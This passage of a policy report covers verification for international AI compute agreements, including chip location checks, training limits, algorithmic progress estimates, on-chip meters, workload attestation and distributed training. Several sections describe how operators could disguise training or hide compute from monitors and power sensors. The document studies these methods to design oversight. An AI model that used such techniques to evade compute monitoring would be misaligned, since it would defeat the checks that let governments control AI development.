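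Export enforcement is less affected by this. It usually aims to keep a rival's total computing power below one's own, and methods that both sides learn make both sides' chips more productive. Knowing where chips are therefore remains useful for preserving a lead, but becomes less useful for preventing a rival from gaining a particular capability at all. The performance limits that determine which chips need a licence can also become outdated.

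### One government's check or two

The United States can run location checks on the chips it exports without China's agreement. It needs Nvidia's cooperation, landmark servers in friendly countries, and buyers who must respond to the checks if they want more chips. Honest buyers might also benefit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports would let chip owners show that their chips had not gone to restricted users, which would reduce the burden of compliance.

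The United States and China would need a different system to check each other's chips. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't help China check those in American data centres or help the United States check the hundreds of thousands that Huawei sells at home. Each government would have to let the other check its own stock, starting with an agreed list of chips.

The two governments would also need a way to trust the keys. The distance limit requires almost no trust, because a Chinese verifier could use its own landmark and clock. But it would rely on keys that Nvidia had put in the chips, and would have to believe that no American agency had copies. An American verifier would have the same worry about Huawei. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique protects chip production well enough against tampering, and suggests having neutral third-party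 authorities check the hardware. Fingerprints that both governments recorded together might make them less dependent on either manufacturer, if the fingerprints worked at scale.

An agreement would also need more precise location checks than export enforcement does. Export enforcement often only needs to show that a chip is outside China, while an agreement might require chips to stay at declared sites. A delay of one millisecond corresponds to 100 km of fibre, so the check could not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one across town. One advantage of this imprecision is that a government could prove its military's chips were in a certain region without revealing the building.

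Inspectors could place a landmark inside each declared site to get a tighter limit on the chips' location, but they would have to make sure nobody moved it. If they are visiting anyway, they can count the chips. A delay check would be most useful between visits, as a cheap daily test of whether the counted chips have left the region.

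## Training limits and the falling compute cost of a capability

A chip can stay where inspectors counted it and still help to train a forbidden model, so an agreement that limits training has to track chips' computation as well as their location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one such agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

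Usage metering could, in principle, accurately enforce a limit on training compute. But as training methods improve, a given capability would take less compute to reach, so a fixed limit would go out of date even if the metering remained accurate.

### Three thresholds and a loophole

The draft lets anyone train with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, such as one for self-driving cars or medical technology.

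Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They too use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, and they set the limit cautiously, slightly below the training compute that good open models needed in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They compare the limit with the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is useful partly because it is inexact. Developers can train a better model with 10^24 FLOP each year, while a 150-kiloton explosion is no more powerful than it was in 1974.

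A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Even if methods never improve, an unregistered cluster could exceed the limit for existing models in about six months. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

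### Building the meter

At first, the agreement would rely on resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Meters inside the chips could later take over some of this work, and Ansari describes three ways to build them. The cheapest uses counters already in H100s, which record operations, memory accesses and data traffic. Nvidia included them for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware. They would suit a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies but not a government checking on a rival.

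In a design by Petrie, the chip itself contains thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls circuitry that the chip can't work without, and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. If a developer has permission to use 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, each chip receives a signed licence for 10^21 FLOP, which it uses up in about 29 days at 40% of peak speed. The blocks then shut off their circuits until a new licence arrives. Each licence has to match a fresh random number from the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old one. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but they are spread across the chip without a sealed enclosure to protect them.

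The third option is the guarantee processor described earlier, which counts operations from inside such an enclosure. It is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole meter. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if the processor handled all its traffic. Ansari suggests using the existing counters domestically soon, and enclosed processors later, where governments need more assurance.

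Any meter of this kind needs an agreed unit. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a rule that counted only one format would give developers a reason to switch to the other. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

The meter's total alone is also too coarse to show whether any single training run broke the limit. A data centre with 20,000 H100s performs 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, perhaps mostly to answer customers' queries. To show that no run broke the limit, the operator could supply a proof of training compute. During each run, the operator saves snapshots of the model and gives the verifier digital fingerprints of the snapshots, the code and the data. The verifier then reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training, as in the spot checks described earlier,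 to check that each leads from one snapshot to the next.

If they do, the verifier can work out the compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual approximation is six operations for each adjustable number in the model and each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 20 billion such numbers on 8 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the limit. But the proof covers only declared runs, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to rule out undeclared ones.

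### How long the number lasts

Suppose that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. A capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If *F* is today's requirement divided by the limit, developers can reach the capability legally after

*t* = ln *F* / ln *g* years.

Suppose a model with an ability that governments want no one to have takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, *F* is 100. The last column of the table replaces the limit with the compute that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can supply in a year, which makes *F* 500.

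| Required compute falls each year by | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s can do it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 9x | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If automated research fits two years of progress into one, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of nine each year instead of three, and a training limit lasts half as long. Setting the limit ten times lower then adds only about one year, instead of 2.1.

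The last column matters more than the one before it, because governments can lower an outdated limit, but lowering it does nothing once 16 unregistered H100s are enough to train the capability, since those chips have no meter. At 3x a year, that point comes a year and a half after the limit goes out of date, and at 60x a year it comes about five months after. Scher and colleagues assume that such a cluster would use 8-bit numbers and run at half its peak speed, which would let it perform 10^24 FLOP in two years. Under those assumptions, the time in the last column at 3x a year is ten months shorter.

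### Where 3x, 6x and 60x come from

The estimate of 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for how well it predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error *L* falls as its size *N* and its training data *D* grow:

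*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then treated each year of better methods as if it had enlarged the model and the data by fixed percentages, and found the percentages that best fitted the results. Together, these percentages imply that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

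Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute, and their capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models of all developers, capability at constant compute rose by 0.297 points a year. One year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

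Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.168. Two of the Llama families imply 5x and 4x a year, and the third implies 20x, for reasons the study could not identify. The full range is 1x to 50x. The central estimate rises to 9x when it is based on the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models. So the 9x row in the table could describe the current rate, without any speed-up from automated research.

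The gap between 3x and 6x may come from a difference in what was measured rather than from faster progress. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while general tests also pick up improvements from the tuning that follows. A treaty should probably use the broader measure, because governments worry about the finished model. The two ranges overlap heavily, so the data don't justify planning around a single figure.

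The 60x figure has much less support. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3x to 60x as the range of existing estimates but does not explain where the 60x comes from. It is just above the highest figure from the Llama families. At 60x a year for two years, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start would take about 3 × 10^22 at the end. 16 H100s could train it in under two months, so testing the claim would take little compute. Until someone does, 60x is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast.

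Progress can also come in jumps that an average hides. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If an invention with as large an effect appeared during an agreement, a limit meant to last four years would last a little over two.

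### Gains that need large runs

The formula assumes that a better method helps a small run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption in their 2025 estimate because they did not have enough data to test it. If the assumption is wrong, the table understates how effective a limit at 10^24 would be.

There are good reasons to doubt the 3x annual rate. From 2014 to 2023, it implies a total saving of about 22,000x, but no saving close to that appears in the 2024 data. Some older designs are also more efficient than the transformer at small scales. The 2024 study estimates the transformer's gain at 6.6x for a run of 10^22 FLOP, almost as much as at 10^25 FLOP. But it assumed that the transformer reduces the error by the same percentage at every scale, so it was almost bound to find similar gains at both.

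*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two inventions: the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it is trained on. Both save more compute the larger the training run. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments. If the finding is right, methods appeared to improve so quickly largely because developers' compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, which made training runs large enough to produce these savings.

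*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which a better algorithm has no value until a developer has enough compute to use it. In reality, some but not all of the progress presumably carries over to runs below the limit. If half of the 3x annual progress did, measured in logarithms, the rate there would be √3, or about 1.7x a year, and the limit in the example would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

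Secrecy may also slow the spread of methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company can keep its best techniques to itself, so that developers with less compute improve more slowly. That would offer some protection against a small group with a rack of old servers, but much less against a government that can ask its leading companies for their methods. In an agreement between the United States and China, cheating by such a government is the main concern.

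### The dispute over acceleration

Automated research could raise *g* above its historical rate. The research organisation Forethought has modelled the software side of the feedback loop described earlier, in which more efficient methods let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The outcome depends largely on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

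A simplified model shows why. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effective workforce. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months and *r* is 2, the next two take 5.7 and 4 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, they take 16 and 32 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI systems do all the research.

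The main objection is that researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments take chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. The finding that much past progress depended on growing compute budgets supports this objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also supports it, arguing that a leap in algorithm quality can't yield an equal leap in capability until developers have the compute to exploit it.

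The best evidence on the other side is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogues past inventions and the compute used to develop each one. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting each developer to eight H100s. The paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count gives every invention equal weight, though, and the transformer was worth far more than most. If the most valuable inventions are in the half that needed more compute, a cap would prevent much more than half of the progress. Even so, the number of inventions that needed so little compute is hard to reconcile with compute being a strict bottleneck.

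Nobody has settled the value of *r*, and the findings described earlier from Cunningham and others and from Anthropic don't show a runaway. It would be reasonable to plan for 3x to 9x and watch for signs of change.

Monitoring AI progress for acceleration is feasible but unreliable. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of capability growth within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. When they applied it to real scores, they estimated that growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the doubling they were looking for. The method also needs a steady supply of new leading models to test, which a ban on large training runs would cut off.

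### Restricting research

Barnett argues that a limit on training can't last unless governments also restrict research. As methods improve, the limit has to fall, and dangerous training fits onto clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough, control through compute would no longer work. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't erase knowledge of a training method, whereas subversion of the monitoring hardware is reversible because engineers can replace it.

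Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for "more than a few months". That looks too pessimistic if the compute needed for a capability falls 3x a year, because a training limit set at a third of the dangerous level would then last a year. If it falls 60x a year, the same limit would last three months. Governments don't know where the dangerous level is, which is a better argument for acting early than the rate of progress alone.

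The draft agreement restricts research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop capabilities from rising under a fixed limit. The agreement would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on evading the limits or improving AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. Each country would pass its own laws and penalties. To check on one another, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in former AI companies and protect whistleblowers.

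The plan depends on having few people to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Their plan would also restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and people outside the leading companies might be able to develop a method that makes small runs more efficient. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to find.

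Automated researchers would make this much harder, because an interviewer can question 5,000 people but can't count the copies of a model. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and there is no known way to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Restrictions on people would therefore be much less effective once a model could do the research, and governments would have to monitor inference as well. The draft is meant to take effect before that point, and Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research suggests there may not be much time left.

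This argument is strong against interviews but weaker against chip-based checks, because automated researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think as well as to test their ideas. In a monitored data centre, inspectors could ask for a complete log of what an AI researcher did, which is better evidence than a person's account of the past year. Small clusters are again the weak point. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that a cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the inventions it catalogues, and a sixteen-chip cluster has twice that many. A secret project would have to split its chips between the AI researcher and its experiments, so it would be slow, but it could still make progress.

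### Lowering the limit

Governments can change the training limit of 10^24. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. In 30 days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9% if efficiency improves 3x a year, and by 29% if it improves 60x a year, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up with steady progress. After a jump in efficiency as large as the transformer's, the limit would have to drop to about 1.4 × 10^23 in a single step.

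The training limit can be lowered without replacing the hardware. With security blocks, the verifier issues smaller licences, and guarantee processors can receive the new limit in a software update. Getting governments to agree is again the slow part, and a government whose companies had just planned their work around the old limit might well veto the change.

The limit also can't be cut indefinitely. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP and has to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. The draft currently requires no permission for training at that level, which 16 H100s can pass in about a week on the draft's assumptions. The largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. By then the agreement would forbid a lot of harmless work, and inspectors would have to search for individual chips.

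Officials would also have to know when to lower the training limit. The draft provides for tests of the models that developers train with permission, to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve. But those developers may use only approved techniques, so the tests reveal little about a method that somebody is keeping secret. Governments would depend on informants and spies to learn about such methods.

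### What a limit does to research

The most hopeful reply to Barnett is that a ban on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could confirm that a new method helps at 10^26, and training budgets would stop growing, which is what made past inventions so valuable. The evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the historical 3x would overstate progress under an agreement, perhaps by a lot.

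Researchers would adapt to the ban, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting compute constraint they might get steadily better at small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that need large amounts of compute from those that help at any scale, and predicts that automated search will be especially good at finding the second kind, because the experiments take little compute. A limit could therefore slow progress overall but shift the remaining progress towards small runs, which are the hardest to detect. The slowdown would probably matter more at first, because so much past progress came with scale, but nobody has tried such a limit, and automated researchers would make the outcome less certain.

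CNAS and Ansari allow 5.5 to 8 years for new chip security functions to spread. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 at a rate of 3x a year, or 20 to 80 at 1.7x. A chip designer who starts now therefore shouldn't build any particular limit into the silicon, and negotiators who agree on a limit of 10^24 today should expect to enforce a different one.

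## Attesting whether a chip is training or answering

A count of operations can't show whether a chip was training a model or answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs workload attestation or an equivalent measurement from outside the chip.

More efficient training methods can undermine a compute limit, but they don't threaten this check in the same way because they still look like training. Other kinds of training may look more like answering, and developers already use one in which the model spends much of its time answering questions.

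### What a signature proves

Attestation begins when a server starts up. Before each piece of software loads, the hardware computes that software's hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. It stores the hashes where later software can't overwrite them. When a verifier sends a random number, the hardware signs the number and the hashes together, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of approved software.

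The signature proves which software loaded, but not what it did afterwards. The same standard program can train a model or run one, depending on the instructions it receives, so the evidence must also cover the operator's code, the model and the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because an operator may deliberately obscure what the code does and where the model is.

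They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use equipment outside it: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest. An engineer can report a forbidden run regardless of its power draw. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the chip and equipment layers until substantial further research is done.

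### Recognising training by its pattern

When many chips pretrain a model together, in each step they compute their updates to the model, then exchange them and wait for the slowest chip to finish. Power use rises during the computation and falls during the exchange, and this cycle repeats about once a second.

Ansari reports that early classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used readings such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. The data came from cooperative users, and Ansari knew of no systematic test against people trying to disguise their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also cautions that such results may not hold for frontier models in commercial data centres.

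Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since run adversarial tests, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises for training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Its accuracy was 98.2% overall and averaged 92.2% on families of disguises it had never seen, but it detected 5 of those 20 families less than 90% of the time. On the hardest cases, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

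Even 98.2% leaves inspectors a lot of work, because the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training. At an honest site with 20,000 chips, that would mean about 600 wrongly flagged chips. The readings also come from the operator's own chips, so a rival government would want protection against false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that don't depend on trusted firmware, but using a sensor outside the chip is simpler.

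*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using one power meter for a whole site. A program looks for a rhythm of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second in the site's power use and follows it as it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise also took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

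These numbers are encouraging for a cheap meter, but they come from simulated data centres. They also depend on the chips training in step and on the rhythm staying in the range the program searches.

Power is a much poorer guide to how much hidden work a chip did. The operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which affect the energy used per operation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate from measurements on Nvidia's A100 that, in the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It falls to 5.9% if the verifier can rerun the declared work and impose the tightest of the other restrictions in the paper. Applied to 20,000 H100s, that would still allow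 about 3 × 10^24 hidden operations in 30 days, three times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

### Committed records and sealed re-runs

Network taps give the verifier something more specific to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres. The taps copy the traffic, hash it and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original records. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records into a sealed facility similar to the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Equipment there reruns the work and releases only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the declared model produced the output.

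The low-trust draft assumes neither government will trust a chip the other could have influenced. It therefore relies on simple devices from separate suppliers that repeat each other's calculations, and on guards and inspectors to make sure nobody has rewired them.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share *f* of the records break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

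1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 5,000 checks a day, a verifier would have a 99% chance of catching an operator within a day if 1 record in 1,000 broke the rules. If 1 in 100,000 did, the chance would be 5% in a day but 95% over two months. The draft doesn't require perfect security because a government that wants to cheat secretly has to pass every check.

However, a failed check does not prove cheating. A stray bit flip or a mistake in the checking software could cause a mismatch, and two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when nobody cheats. The draft calls for tests to learn the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure to decide whether each mismatch came from error or malice. Without such a procedure, a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

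### Training that consists largely of answering

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes the common version. The developer gives a pretrained model a question, such as a maths problem, and the model writes several answers. A checker scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely, and the updated model answers the next questions.

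By the approximation used earlier, training a model with *N* adjustable numbers on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT* FLOP. Generating *T* tokens takes about 2*NT*, according to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the total FLOP. If the developer keeps only the most useful quarter of the answers, training falls to 1.5*NT* while generation stays at 2*NT*, or 57% of the total.

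Generation takes up a larger share of chip time than of computation, because writing one token after another uses a chip less fully. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. If training runs at 30% of peak and generation at 5%, chips in the second example spend 89% of their time generating answers.

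A classifier that labels time spent generating answers for training as inference is correct. The developer can also generate the answers on separate chips that do no training and only receive a fresh copy of the model periodically. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for changes to a model's numbers in memory, which they think could be feasible within three years. This would reveal which chips update the model, but on the others it would show only that a new copy had arrived, which also happens when a company releases a new version. A training limit should therefore count the FLOP used to generate answers for training, or it would miss more than half of the work in the second example.

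Where the answers go is a better clue. Customers' answers leave the data centre, while training answers go to a checker and then to the chips that update the model. A network tap might detect the difference, although developers can also train on answers their models gave to customers. Power use over a day might help too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) contrasts the steady load of training with the irregular load of inference. A site that supposedly serves the public but runs at full power all night would be worth inspecting, although it might be running a legitimate overnight batch.

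Estimates of how much training compute goes to reinforcement learning vary widely. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis considered the amount generally small compared with pretraining. But Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later attributed 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, to reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

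The clearest published figures come from experiments on small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million adjustable numbers to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far smaller than any an agreement would need to cover, and developers don't necessarily use the best share. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, spent more on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. That would put the share above half, though the source is a marketing blog. A verifier should probably plan for a share anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

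### More capability without more training

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute on each answer, which they call inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and let a checker choose the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the checker can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 500 give more than 99%.

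Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference in this way. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are roughly right, a developer could reach the capability within the draft agreement's limit, and every chip could truthfully attest that it was only answering questions.

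The extra compute is some protection, because 500 attempts use 500 times as much as one, and the developer needs more for each new problem. That would deter a company with millions of customers more than a government with one important question. Automated research also consists largely of inference, so governments worried about either use would need rules on which models may run and for what purposes. Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

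### Forbidden patterns or approved programs

A verifier can either look for patterns of forbidden work and allow everything else, or allow only declared programs and models and investigate everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared the two approaches using a current sensor on a single Nvidia H200.

The detector for declared work learned only from recordings of the chip reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Although it had no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

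A classifier that learned from examples of training did nearly as well, but only when it also had recordings of the declared work from the same chip. Kimpson also tried two classifiers from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), whose method was 97% accurate in their own tests. One flagged all of the declared prompt reading as training. The other made few such errors but completely missed one of three runs that mixed training with inference. A verifier could not have known in advance which of these mistakes to expect.

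The detector for declared work raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because the chip was working for only half an hour of the test. An alarm indicates only that work was undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would also trigger one.

The recordings are the main weakness. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But when the recordings contained training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings being made and keep testing the detector with work they know to be training.

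The experiment included no reinforcement learning. An operator who declares text generation and then generates answers for reinforcement learning would probably pass, because the chip is doing what the operator declared. Re-running sampled records has a better chance of exposing this. After the first update, the chips are no longer running the approved model, and their answers start to differ from that model's. One tiny update might be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding differences, but the combined effect of many updates should be detectable. But if the developer saves the approved model's answers and uses them to train a different model elsewhere, every sample will match.

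The table gives the likely results at a site that has declared only inference with an approved model. Most follow from how the checks work, not from tests.

| What the operator really does | Classifier for known training | Power check on declared work | Sampled re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Usually flags it | Flags it | Flag it |
| Training by an unknown method | May miss it | Flags it if the power draw differs | Flag it if a tap recorded it |
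| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Misses it | Misses it | Flag it once the model has changed enough |
| Giving the approved model more time per question | Misses it | Misses it | Flag it only if the rules limit use |

A list of approved programs is therefore more likely than a classifier to keep working against an unknown training method, because the verifier doesn't need to know what the method looks like. But the list is more intrusive, because it requires the operator to keep detailed records, including customers' data, and to load some of them into a facility that a rival helped to secure. A classifier can work from power and temperature readings, which add no measurable load to the chip and contain no text or code. These readings still need some protection, since researchers have worked out a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. The low-trust draft's target,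 which is not an estimate, is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

Requiring chips to run only approved programs would also burden researchers. A site that serves customers may run the same few programs for months, so its list of approved programs can be short. A research site runs new code every day, and AI systems could write it much faster than two governments could approve it. AI reviewers might keep up, if both governments trusted them. Until then, an agreement could use approved lists at the sites that serve customers and confine new code to a few research sites, where inspectors would rerun samples of the declared training. This would slow research, but a government that wanted the agreement might not mind.

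### Flaws in the firmware

The AI systems that could help attackers extract keys could also find flaws in the firmware that attestation relies on. Ansari argues that a treaty needs tampering to be evident rather than impossible, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. This standard suits a sealed box, but altered firmware might keep signing reports that look normal.

The low-trust draft reduces the danger by making its taps too simple to reprogram and comparing the hashes from several of them. An attacker would then have to make every device produce the same false record, and the record would have to hold up when the verifier asked for a sample. If the hashes differed, that alone wouldn't prove a violation. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate and gives the operator a chance to explain.

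## Training across many small sites

Sensors, network taps and sampled re-runs only work at sites that inspectors know about. To avoid them, a developer could try to spread a training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but researchers are steadily overcoming that problem.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and learns from its own share of the data. At every step, the groups exchange and average their changes to every number in the model, so that all the copies stay identical.

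Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The model has 671 billion adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, exchanging them once would take about 8 days, and training needed roughly 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years. Modern data centres avoid this delay with links of 400 gigabits a second or more, which is a large part of why developers put their chips in the same building.

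### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets the copies drift apart for a while before averaging them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave each site a copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each site trains alone for *H* steps and then sends out only the difference between the model it started with and the one it has now. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ_m is the version at site *m* after *H* steps, the average difference over *M* sites is

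Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θ_m).

A second optimiser updates the shared model with one large step, using Δ as the direction and adding momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then downloads the updated model and starts the next round.

With *H* set to 500, the sites communicated 500 times less often. Eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters slightly better than ordinary training did with the same data and compute. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training. But the largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

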